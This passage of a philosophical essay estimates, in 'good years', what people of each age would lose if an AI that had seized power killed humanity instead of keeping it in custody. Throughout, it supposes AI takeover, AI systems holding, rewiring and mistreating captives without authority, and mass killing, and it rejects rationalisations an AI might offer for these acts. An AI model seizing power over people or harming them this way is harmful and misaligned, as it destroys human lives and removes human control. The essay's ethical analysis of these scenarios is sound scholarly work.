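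Other philosophers are divided too. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27% leaned towards calling it survival and 54% towards death, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. For Parfit's machine, which builds a living body, the figures were 35% and 40%. Doubts that software can be conscious may explain some of the extra pessimism about uploading. The survey probably understates support for Parfit's position, since a philosopher could answer "death" and still agree with him that a replica is about as good as survival.

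Greenblatt's test, whether the person would accept the upload on reflection, is a practical response to this disagreement. Under this test, the same procedure counts as survival for someone who shares Parfit's view and as death for someone who shares McMahan's. But McMahan rejects the idea that a person's beliefs about their survival determine whether they survive. If survival requires the same brain, even someone who eagerly chooses to be uploaded dies.

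This dispute could affect a large share of the people an AI spared. Greenblatt estimates that uploading would take fewer resources than any other form of custody, so an AI with very little interest in sparing humans might choose it, and many philosophers would call that death.

### The erased mind

In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, a scientist plans to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires, and then torture your body. McMahan thinks it would be rational to fear both, as long as your brain remained capable of consciousness throughout. But that continuity alone gives you little reason to care about later benefits, so if the scientist promised a luxurious holiday instead of torture, you probably wouldn't look forward to it.

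*How Many of Us are There?* (Tierney, Howard and colleagues) reviews some evidence that other people share this intuition. In one survey, over 80% of participants denied that a future person with none of their memories could be them. But when researchers asked people to imagine surgery that permanently removed their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by painful injections, most agreed that they would feel the pain. *Intuitions about personal identity* (Nichols and Bruno) similarly found that how a case is framed affects whether people think they must keep their psychology to survive.

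In other experiments, some participants read that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the time they leave college, and others read that it stays stable. Those who read about change were more likely to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In a study by Tierney and colleagues, participants who read about change also thought they deserved less punishment for cheating on an exam a year earlier. But when the team asked 132 people how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or a year, reading about change made no significant difference.

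This fits the idea that weaker connection reduces concern about benefits more than concern about pain, but isn't strong evidence for it. Participants read about ordinary personal change, not the destruction of a mind, and nobody asked them about future pleasures.

The idea matters most for captives whom an AI both alters and mistreats. Suppose it rewires the 30-year-old, leaving a connection of 0.2, and then keeps them in pain at a quality weight of −0.4 for 50 years. We should count the suffering in full, as −20, because the rewired person would feel all of it. Death is then the better outcome by 20 good years, just as it was without the rewiring. If we multiplied everything by 0.2, the suffering would count as only −4, and the AI could claim that rewiring people before hurting them spares them most of the harm, as if it dulled the pain like an anaesthetic.

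McMahan's argument is strongest for torture immediately after the erasure. He is less sure that bare continuity gives people reason to fear harms in the distant future, but he thinks people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease have reason to dread any pain in its final stages, when their minds will no longer be connected even from one day to the next. That case seems closer to decades of mistreatment in custody.

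Most years would contain both good and bad. If each year after the rewiring contains pleasures worth 0.9 and suffering worth −0.5, it is worth 0.4 to the person living it. Applying the connection weight of 0.2 only to the pleasures gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32 a year, or −16 over 50 years, which would make death better than a life that is well worth living. McMahan can avoid this result because he lets happiness compensate for suffering within a life. One workable rule is to calculate each year's net quality first and apply the connection weight only if it is positive. The 50 years then count as 0.4 × 0.2 × 50 = 4 good years.

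### Coming to prefer custody

People can also change a great deal in custody without any rewiring. By 60, the 30-year-old might have married someone they met there, raised a child, and grown to love whatever work the AI allows. They might honestly say they would not swap this life for the free one they would otherwise have had.

McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, explains how such a preference can be rational. A young philosopher hopes for a job in a prestigious department, where her life would go better, but has to take one in a weaker department. For a while she regrets it. Then she falls in love with a colleague there and they have a child. She can now be glad she didn't get the better job, even though the life she missed would have been better. Too much of what she cares about would be missing from it, and she might hardly recognise the person she would have become. McMahan calls this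 the *divergent lives problem*.

A contented 60-year-old in custody may therefore have no reason to regret the takeover, but they still lost something. The philosopher's actual life is, by assumption, the worse of the two. Likewise, the 30-year-old loses 20 good years to custody at a quality weight of 0.6, however they feel about it later. The takeover also wrecked plans and relationships that already mattered to them at 30. McMahan thinks the problem matters much less morally when an adult is harmed, because the adult already has strong interests that the harm can frustrate.

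The problem is more serious for a newborn. McMahan imagines a girl who would have become a concert pianist if an injury before birth had not made her hands less dexterous. She never develops that ambition and becomes a philosophy professor instead. Children who grow up in custody might likewise never want the things they missed, and might never have reason to wish for a life in which their own partners and children did not exist. Growing up in custody instead of freedom still makes a newborn's life worse by 32 good years, but it is doubtful that this loss frustrates interests the child will later have, because many of those interests would never form. An AI could not use this argument to excuse hurting the children, because everyone has an interest in avoiding suffering, whatever life they lead.

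The philosopher has to weigh one full life against another, but someone the AI spared has to compare their life with no life at all. Almost anyone with a life worth living would be glad that the AI let them live, including people it had rewired, however weak their connection to their former selves. So we can't infer from their later gladness how strong an interest they had in surviving at the time of the takeover.

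The contentment of people who have adapted to custody may still be evidence of how good their lives are. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how you feel about a life while living it counts, not how you would have felt about it if you had never lived it. On that view, we should give their contentment weight. We should not lower their connection weight just because they changed over thirty years in custody, since they would also have changed over thirty years of freedom.

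Suppose the 30-year-old's life in custody has a quality weight of 0.4 for the first 20 years and then, as they adapt, 0.7 for the next 30. Without any fading, those years are worth 8 + 21 = 29 good years to the person facing death at 30. The rewired life is worth only 9 good years to them, even though the rewired person is happier in every year.

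## Calculating the loss by age and adding it up

Most of the examples so far have been about one 30-year-old, but a takeover would happen to people of every age. Age matters to the loss because it largely determines how many years a person has left and, on McMahan's account, also affects how strongly the person is connected to those years.

### Five people aged 1 to 85

GeoRank's *life expectancy* republishes the UN's 2026 life table for the world, in which a one-year-old has 74.7 years left on average, a ten-year-old 66.8, a 30-year-old 48.0, a 60-year-old 21.7 and an 85-year-old 6.3. The average 30-year-old therefore dies at 78. At a quality weight of 0.6, this person loses 28.8 good years by being killed, slightly fewer than the 30 in the earlier examples, which assumed death at 80.

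As illustrations, we can give custody a quality weight of 0.6 if it is fairly comfortable, 0.1 if it is barely worth living through, and −0.2 if it is somewhat worse than being dead.

McMahan's account also needs a connection weight. The simplest choice is a weight that rises in a straight line from 0 at birth to 1 at age 15, close to one of the versions the Happier Lives Institute tried. The one-year-old's weight is then 1/15 and the ten-year-old's is 10/15. We apply the weight only when life in custody is good on balance, and count suffering in full.

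| Age | Years left | Life comparative account, 0.6 | McMahan's account, 0.6 | Life comparative account, 0.1 | McMahan's account, 0.1 | Both accounts, −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.7 | 44.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | −14.9 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 4.5 | −13.4 |
| 30 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | −9.6 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −4.3 |
| 85 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.3 |

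The table gives each loss in good years. A negative loss means the person would be better off dead than in custody. On the strict Epicurean view, every loss would be zero.

The two deprivation accounts agree on whether each person loses or gains by dying, unless the quality of the life ahead changes from good to bad. Otherwise, a connection weight between 0 and 1 can shrink a loss but can't turn it into a gain, so people who disagree about McMahan's account can still agree, at every age, about whether custody is better than death. But if 300 pleasant years would be followed by inescapable tedium, giving the later years less weight can reverse the answer.

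The accounts differ on who loses most. On the life comparative account, the one-year-old loses most, over one and a half times as much as the 30-year-old. On McMahan's account, the one-year-old loses less than anyone else in the table, including the 85-year-old. Many people will find that hard to believe, and it depends on an assumed level of connection at birth, which nobody has measured. If connection is 0.25 at birth, the figure Millum chose for his example, and still reaches 1 at 15, the one-year-old loses 13.4 good years, slightly more than the 60-year-old.

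The order of the ten-year-old and the 30-year-old depends just as much on our assumptions. If connection were complete by 13 instead of 15, the ten-year-old would lose more than the 30-year-old. In this model 15-year-olds lose most, at 37.2 good years, but only because we chose 15 as the age of full connection. If we had chosen 25, 25-year-olds would lose most. McMahan notes that Millum and others use *gradualism* for any view on which the loss rises and then falls with age, and the table follows from one such view with an arbitrary peak.

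#### A person with advanced dementia

None of the five people has dementia, which can break psychological connections late in life. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia would live three more years in custody at a quality weight of 0.6, and her connection to those years is 0.1. Death costs her 1.8 good years on the life comparative account and 0.18, about two months, on McMahan's. If custody is painful and has a quality weight of −0.2, death leaves her better off by 0.6 good years on both accounts.

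An AI might also treat her. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the lost neurons. If the treatment gave her 20 healthy years in custody, she would lose 12 good years by being killed, on the life comparative account. But the new neurons might not contain her old memories. If her connection to the recovered person were still 0.1, her loss would be 1.2 on McMahan's account.

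### The world total

Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, gives the UN's projection for July 2026 in five-year age groups. It comes to 8.30 billion people, of whom 24.1% are under 15 and 10.6% are 65 or over. (The French demographic institute's table, INED's *All countries*, has the same total, though it uses the same UN projections.)

To estimate what all these people would lose, we multiply the size of each group by the average years left at the middle of its age range. For example, the 596 million people aged 30 to 34 have about 45.75 years left each, or 27 billion years in total. Together, the groups have about 372 billion years left, or 45 per person. Bostrom's figure of 40 is lower because it is based on life expectancy at birth, and people who have survived childhood live longer on average than newborns will.

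At a quality weight of 0.6, humanity would lose about 223 billion good years by being killed instead of kept in custody. With the connection weight rising to 1 at age 15, the total is 181 billion. The next table shows how the totals change when we vary one assumption at a time, or two in the last row.

| Assumption changed | Life comparative account, billions of good years | McMahan's account, billions of good years |
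| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 223 | 181 |
| Quality weight of 0.1 | 37 | 30 |
| Quality weight of −0.2 | −74 | −74 |
| The AI kills everyone after ten years of custody | 48 | 42 |
| The AI cures ageing, giving everyone 1,400 years | 6,970 | 6,150 |
| Full connection at 5 | 223 | 209 |
| Full connection at 25 | 223 | 156 |
| Connection also fades by 2% a year | 223 | 117 |
| The AI cures ageing, and connection fades by 2% a year | 6,970 | 212 |

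The totals depend most on how long custody lasts. A cure for ageing multiplies the life comparative total by about 31, while that total falls by nearly four fifths if the AI changes its mind after ten years. On McMahan's account, a cure multiplies the total by 34 if connection doesn't fade over time, but doesn't quite double it with a 2% fade.

Quality is the next most important assumption, and the only one of these that can make the total negative. On the life comparative account, each 0.1 change in the quality weight changes the total by 37 billion good years.

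The choice between the two accounts matters less than the philosophical literature might suggest. With ordinary lifespans and no fading, it changes the total by 42 billion good years, as much as lowering the quality weight from 0.6 to 0.49. The two accounts treat everyone aged 15 or over identically, and about three quarters of the world's people are in that group. Whether custody would be comfortable or bleak affects the total much more than whether one follows Broome or McMahan.

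The choice of account does greatly change each age group's share of the total. Children under 15 bear 37% of the loss on the life comparative account and 22% on McMahan's. Children under five bear 13% and 3%. If an AI spared only some people, these shares would matter more than the total.

#### Problems with the life table

Using the world's average remaining years for each age group probably overstates how long children have left to live, because children are a larger share of the population in places where people die younger. Africa has a median age of 19.5 and a life expectancy at birth of 64.8 years, compared with 43.1 and 79.9 in Europe. But a life table uses only this year's death rates, so people would live longer than it implies if medicine kept improving after a takeover.

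Separate national tables would fix part of the first problem but create a worse one. By GeoRank's figures, the average 30-year-old has about 57 years left in the country with the highest life expectancy at that age and about 35 in the country with the lowest. At a quality weight of 0.6, the first would lose 34 good years and the second 21. The difference comes from today's poverty, disease and violence, which an AI in total control might or might not leave in place. If it gave everyone the same food and medicine, most of the gap would disappear. Using national tables without considering whether these conditions would continue would treat people in poor countries as having less to lose because of problems that custody could end.

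### When individual losses don't add up

The world total compares a world in which everyone is dead with a world in which everyone is in custody. Measuring each person's loss separately and adding up the 8.3 billion results can overstate or understate that total.

Adding up each person's loss gives too small a total if we imagine sparing each person alone, as in the earlier example of a thousand people. At the 0.2 we gave to life on an empty planet, 372 billion years are worth 74 billion good years instead of 223 billion. Even 74 billion is too high for people spared alone, because a one-year-old would die within days and so would lose almost nothing by being killed, despite having the most years ahead in our calculation.

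The total can also be far too large even when every individual comparison is correct, because the alternatives can't all happen together. Suppose the AI would keep a thousand people in a shelter and couldn't keep more. Each of the 8.3 billion people could truthfully say that they might have been one of the thousand, and so lost a life in the shelter by being killed. Adding up these losses at a quality weight of 0.6 gives 223 billion good years. But the shelter could provide only about 27,000, because a thousand people of typical ages have about 45 years left each.

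Adding up grief causes a similar error. If each death on its own would take two good years from the survivors through grief, again as an illustration, then 8.3 billion separate deaths would take about 17 billion. But if the AI killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to grieve, so none of those years would be lost to grief.

The remedy in each case is to describe both outcomes completely, including who is alive in each, before adding up the differences for each person.

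### Can rival theories agree about age?

Health officials face the same disagreement about age when they decide whose deaths to prevent first. In *'Overlapping consensus' on deaths early in life*, Greaves (2015) asks whether people with different moral theories could still agree on how bad death is at each age.

The original DALY method counted the years of life lost for a death at any age from birth onwards, but counted nothing for a stillbirth. The counted loss from a death therefore jumped from zero to its maximum at birth. In 2006, Jamison and colleagues suggested multiplying the years lost by a weight that starts at 0 and reaches 1 at some later age, for which Greaves writes "15? 30?". The table of five people uses the same calculation. The weight fits the common belief that death is worst between about 15 and 30, but Greaves points out that this does not explain why we should use it.

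McMahan's account offers one explanation of the weight, which could represent the average strength of a person's connection to their later years. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen favoured this explanation partly because it should be uncontroversial. Few people would deny that we should prevent greater misfortunes first, and the designers of the DALY wanted the measure to reflect shared values.

Greaves replies that no explanation will be uncontroversial. A complete theory has to compare a life that ends at a given age with the person never having been conceived. That question belongs to *population axiology*, the study of which populations are better than others, where philosophers notoriously disagree. But Greaves shows how several rival theories could arrive at a similar curve:

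- Someone who thinks a death is bad only if it is bad for a person could say that personhood comes in degrees, so that a fetus is hardly a person and an adult is fully one.
- *Critical-level* theorists think that a new life makes the world better only if it contains more than some minimum amount of good. They could let that minimum rise with age. If it rose steadily from 0 to 40 good years by age 30 and then stopped, for example, a life ending at 30 would fall short by 10, the largest shortfall at any age, and a life ending at 40 would break even.
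- *Total* utilitarians add up all the good in every life, so they seem to have to say that even a very short happy life is better than none. But they also count effects on other people. Children are expensive and don't work, so the worst outcome might be a death at about 15, after others have paid for the child's upbringing and before the child has given much back.

Greaves wonders whether this last argument is callous, but notes that people in surveys mention lost investment. If all these theories led to the same weights, governments could use those weights even if people disagreed about the reasons for them. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*.

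Greaves is unsure that the theories agree. Each can produce the popular curve, but the most plausible version of each might not, and the adjustments needed to produce it might have unwelcome effects elsewhere in health policy. The popular belief may also be a poor guide to what the victim lost, for example if it comes from how much relatives grieve.

Another reason to doubt that the agreement would extend to a takeover is that the utilitarian argument depends on what a 15-year-old would later have done for other people. In custody, machines might do all the useful work, and if everyone were killed, there would be no other people to help. The money parents had already spent would be gone in both outcomes. So a total utilitarian who ranked deaths in a hospital in the same order as McMahan could rank them differently in a takeover, and go back to counting the years of life lost.

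Greaves suggests instead treating the disagreement as moral uncertainty and averaging the rival curves, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. If we give each deprivation account a 50% chance, the one-year-old's loss is 23.9 good years, the ten-year-old's is 33.4 and the 30-year-old's is still 28.8. The ten-year-old then has the largest loss of the five people, although neither account gives that result on its own. This is a reasonable compromise for somebody who has to rank people of different ages. But if McMahan is right that his account measures the strength of an interest rather than how much worse a life is, the calculation averages two different things.

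### Extra weight for people who are worse off

All of these totals give a good year the same weight, whoever would have lived it. *Prioritarians*, however, think a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. Bostrom finds that weighting benefits this way favours launching superintelligence sooner.

To apply the idea to killing and custody, we have to decide what makes someone worse off. One natural answer is having had less good in their life as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the importance of a lifetime is the square root of the number of good years in it, and that every year before the takeover was an ordinary good one. The one-year-old's lifetime total is 1 if they are killed and 45.8 if they live on in custody, so the square root rises from 1 to 6.8, a difference of 5.8. For the 30-year-old it rises from 5.5 to 7.7, a difference of 2.2. The one-year-old's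 loss therefore counts for 2.6 times as much as the 30-year-old's, compared with 1.6 times without the extra weight. The 85-year-old's loss falls from about an eighth of the 30-year-old's to an eleventh.

Among people of the same age, the same method gives more weight to those who have had hard lives. A 30-year-old who has had only 10 good years would count 1.4 times as much as one who has had 30.

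This seems attractive as a way of deciding whom an AI should spare if it won't spare everyone, but it less clearly belongs in a measure of what each person loses. McKerlie discusses a good test case in the review essay *The Ethics of Killing*. A 30-year-old who would have lived only another five years dies, and so does a 60-year-old who would have had another fifteen happy ones. Many people still feel that the 30-year-old suffered the worse fate. They are right on what McMahan calls the *previous gain account*, because the 60-year-old had already had so much. But at a quality weight of 0.6, the 30-year-old would lose 3 good years by being killed, and the 60-year-old would lose 9.

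McKerlie doubts that the feeling is really about death. He thinks someone who had little good ahead of them anyway seems to be the victim of life rather than of death. That seems right. The 30-year-old has a strong claim to our sympathy and perhaps to our help, but they lost less by dying than the 60-year-old did.

Past good fortune can also reduce the value of what lies ahead. McMahan suggests that composing a 40th symphony may have added less to Mozart's life than composing the 10th, even if both were equally good as music. McKerlie points out that this fits the ordinary deprivation account, because it concerns how much the next symphony would have been worth to Mozart. In a comparison with custody, this effect should change the quality weight of the later years. Lowering that weight because a person had already achieved a lot, and then giving their loss less priority for the same reason,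 would count those achievements twice.

### The difference between harm and wrong

A man with one day to live in custody, at a quality weight of 0.6, would lose less than two thousandths of a good year if an AI killed him at the start of that day. The loss measures *harm*, which is how much worse things go for him. Whether killing him is *wrong*, and how seriously, is a separate question, so a small loss doesn't make the killing trivial.

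In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan argues that killing any self-conscious, competent person is equally wrong, however much good lies ahead of them, because it fails to respect their worth. On this view, killing the man with a day to live is as wrong as killing the 30-year-old, though the 30-year-old loses over 17,000 times as much. Killing the 60-year-old or the 85-year-old in the table would be just as wrong.

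The total of 223 billion good years therefore doesn't measure how wrong it would be to kill everyone. If the AI were going to end custody after one day anyway, the total loss would be about 14 million good years, over ten thousand times smaller, but the AI would still be killing 8.3 billion people who had a claim to respect. Custody also wrongs people if AI systems hold them using power that nobody gave those systems, and good years don't measure that wrong either.

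McMahan's principle of equal wrongness doesn't cover fetuses and very young infants. He thinks they lack the self-consciousness that gives people their worth, so the wrongness of killing them depends mostly on their interest in living on. By this reasoning, a newborn counts for little on both measures, because its interest in living on is weak and it isn't yet owed respect.

One reply is that a newborn will become a person with that worth. McMahan answers by comparing the newborn to a canvas on which an artist has painted only the first shapes and colours. It might become a beautiful painting, which is a reason to preserve it, but destroying it now is not the same as destroying a beautiful painting. McKerlie changes the example to a finished painting that is garish now but will be beautiful once its colours set in three hours. It is hard to believe that this painting has no value of its own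 now and will have immense value three hours later.

This is a good objection to treating potential as irrelevant, though a newborn is much further from being an adult than the painting is from being finished. The objection is stronger for the one-year-old, whose mind is developing quickly. Readers who accept it have a reason to object strongly to killing small children even if they accept McMahan's low figure for what the children lose.

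### How people die, and what dies with them

The world total also leaves out the manner of dying. If everyone suffered the half-year's worth of fear and pain that we assumed earlier for a slow or expected killing, that would add about 4 billion good years to the loss, only 2% of 223 billion. But if custody had a quality weight of 0.1, the same suffering would be 11% of the total, and it would nearly double the 85-year-old's loss, from 0.6 to 1.1 good years.

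Half a year may be too low if people understood what was happening as they were being killed. In an ordinary disaster, people comfort one another with the thought that their children will survive or that others will rebuild. They would not have that comfort if they knew an AI was killing everyone.

Finally, the total covers only people alive at the time of the takeover, so how much of the case against extinction it includes depends on why someone objects to extinction.

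Some philosophers think human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On their view, if an AI killed everyone instead of keeping them in custody, almost all of the loss would be 223 billion good years of life plus the suffering of dying. If it killed 99% of people, chosen without regard to age, the victims would lose about 221 billion of those years. Killing the last 1% would add another 2 billion, and on this view those deaths would be no worse for being the last.

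Parfit thought that killing the last 1% of people would be far worse than killing the other 99%, because it would also prevent every future generation. People who share this view may also mourn the end of art, science and friendship, or the unfinished projects that earlier generations left behind. For them, the total loss to the people killed is only a small part of what extinction would destroy.

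A few philosophers, including Benatar, think it would be better if there were no more humans. Most of them still oppose killing people, and would prefer humanity to end through everyone freely choosing not to have children. So they too can think the killing would be a terrible loss to its victims, while welcoming a world without humans afterwards.

These views differ most clearly if nobody dies early. Suppose an AI keeps everyone in comfortable custody until they die of old age, but persuades them all, with honest arguments, not to have children. Within about 120 years there would be no humans left, but nobody would have lost any years by being killed, so the total would be zero. Someone who cares only about suffering and early deaths would have no objection to this, while Parfit would still consider it a disaster.
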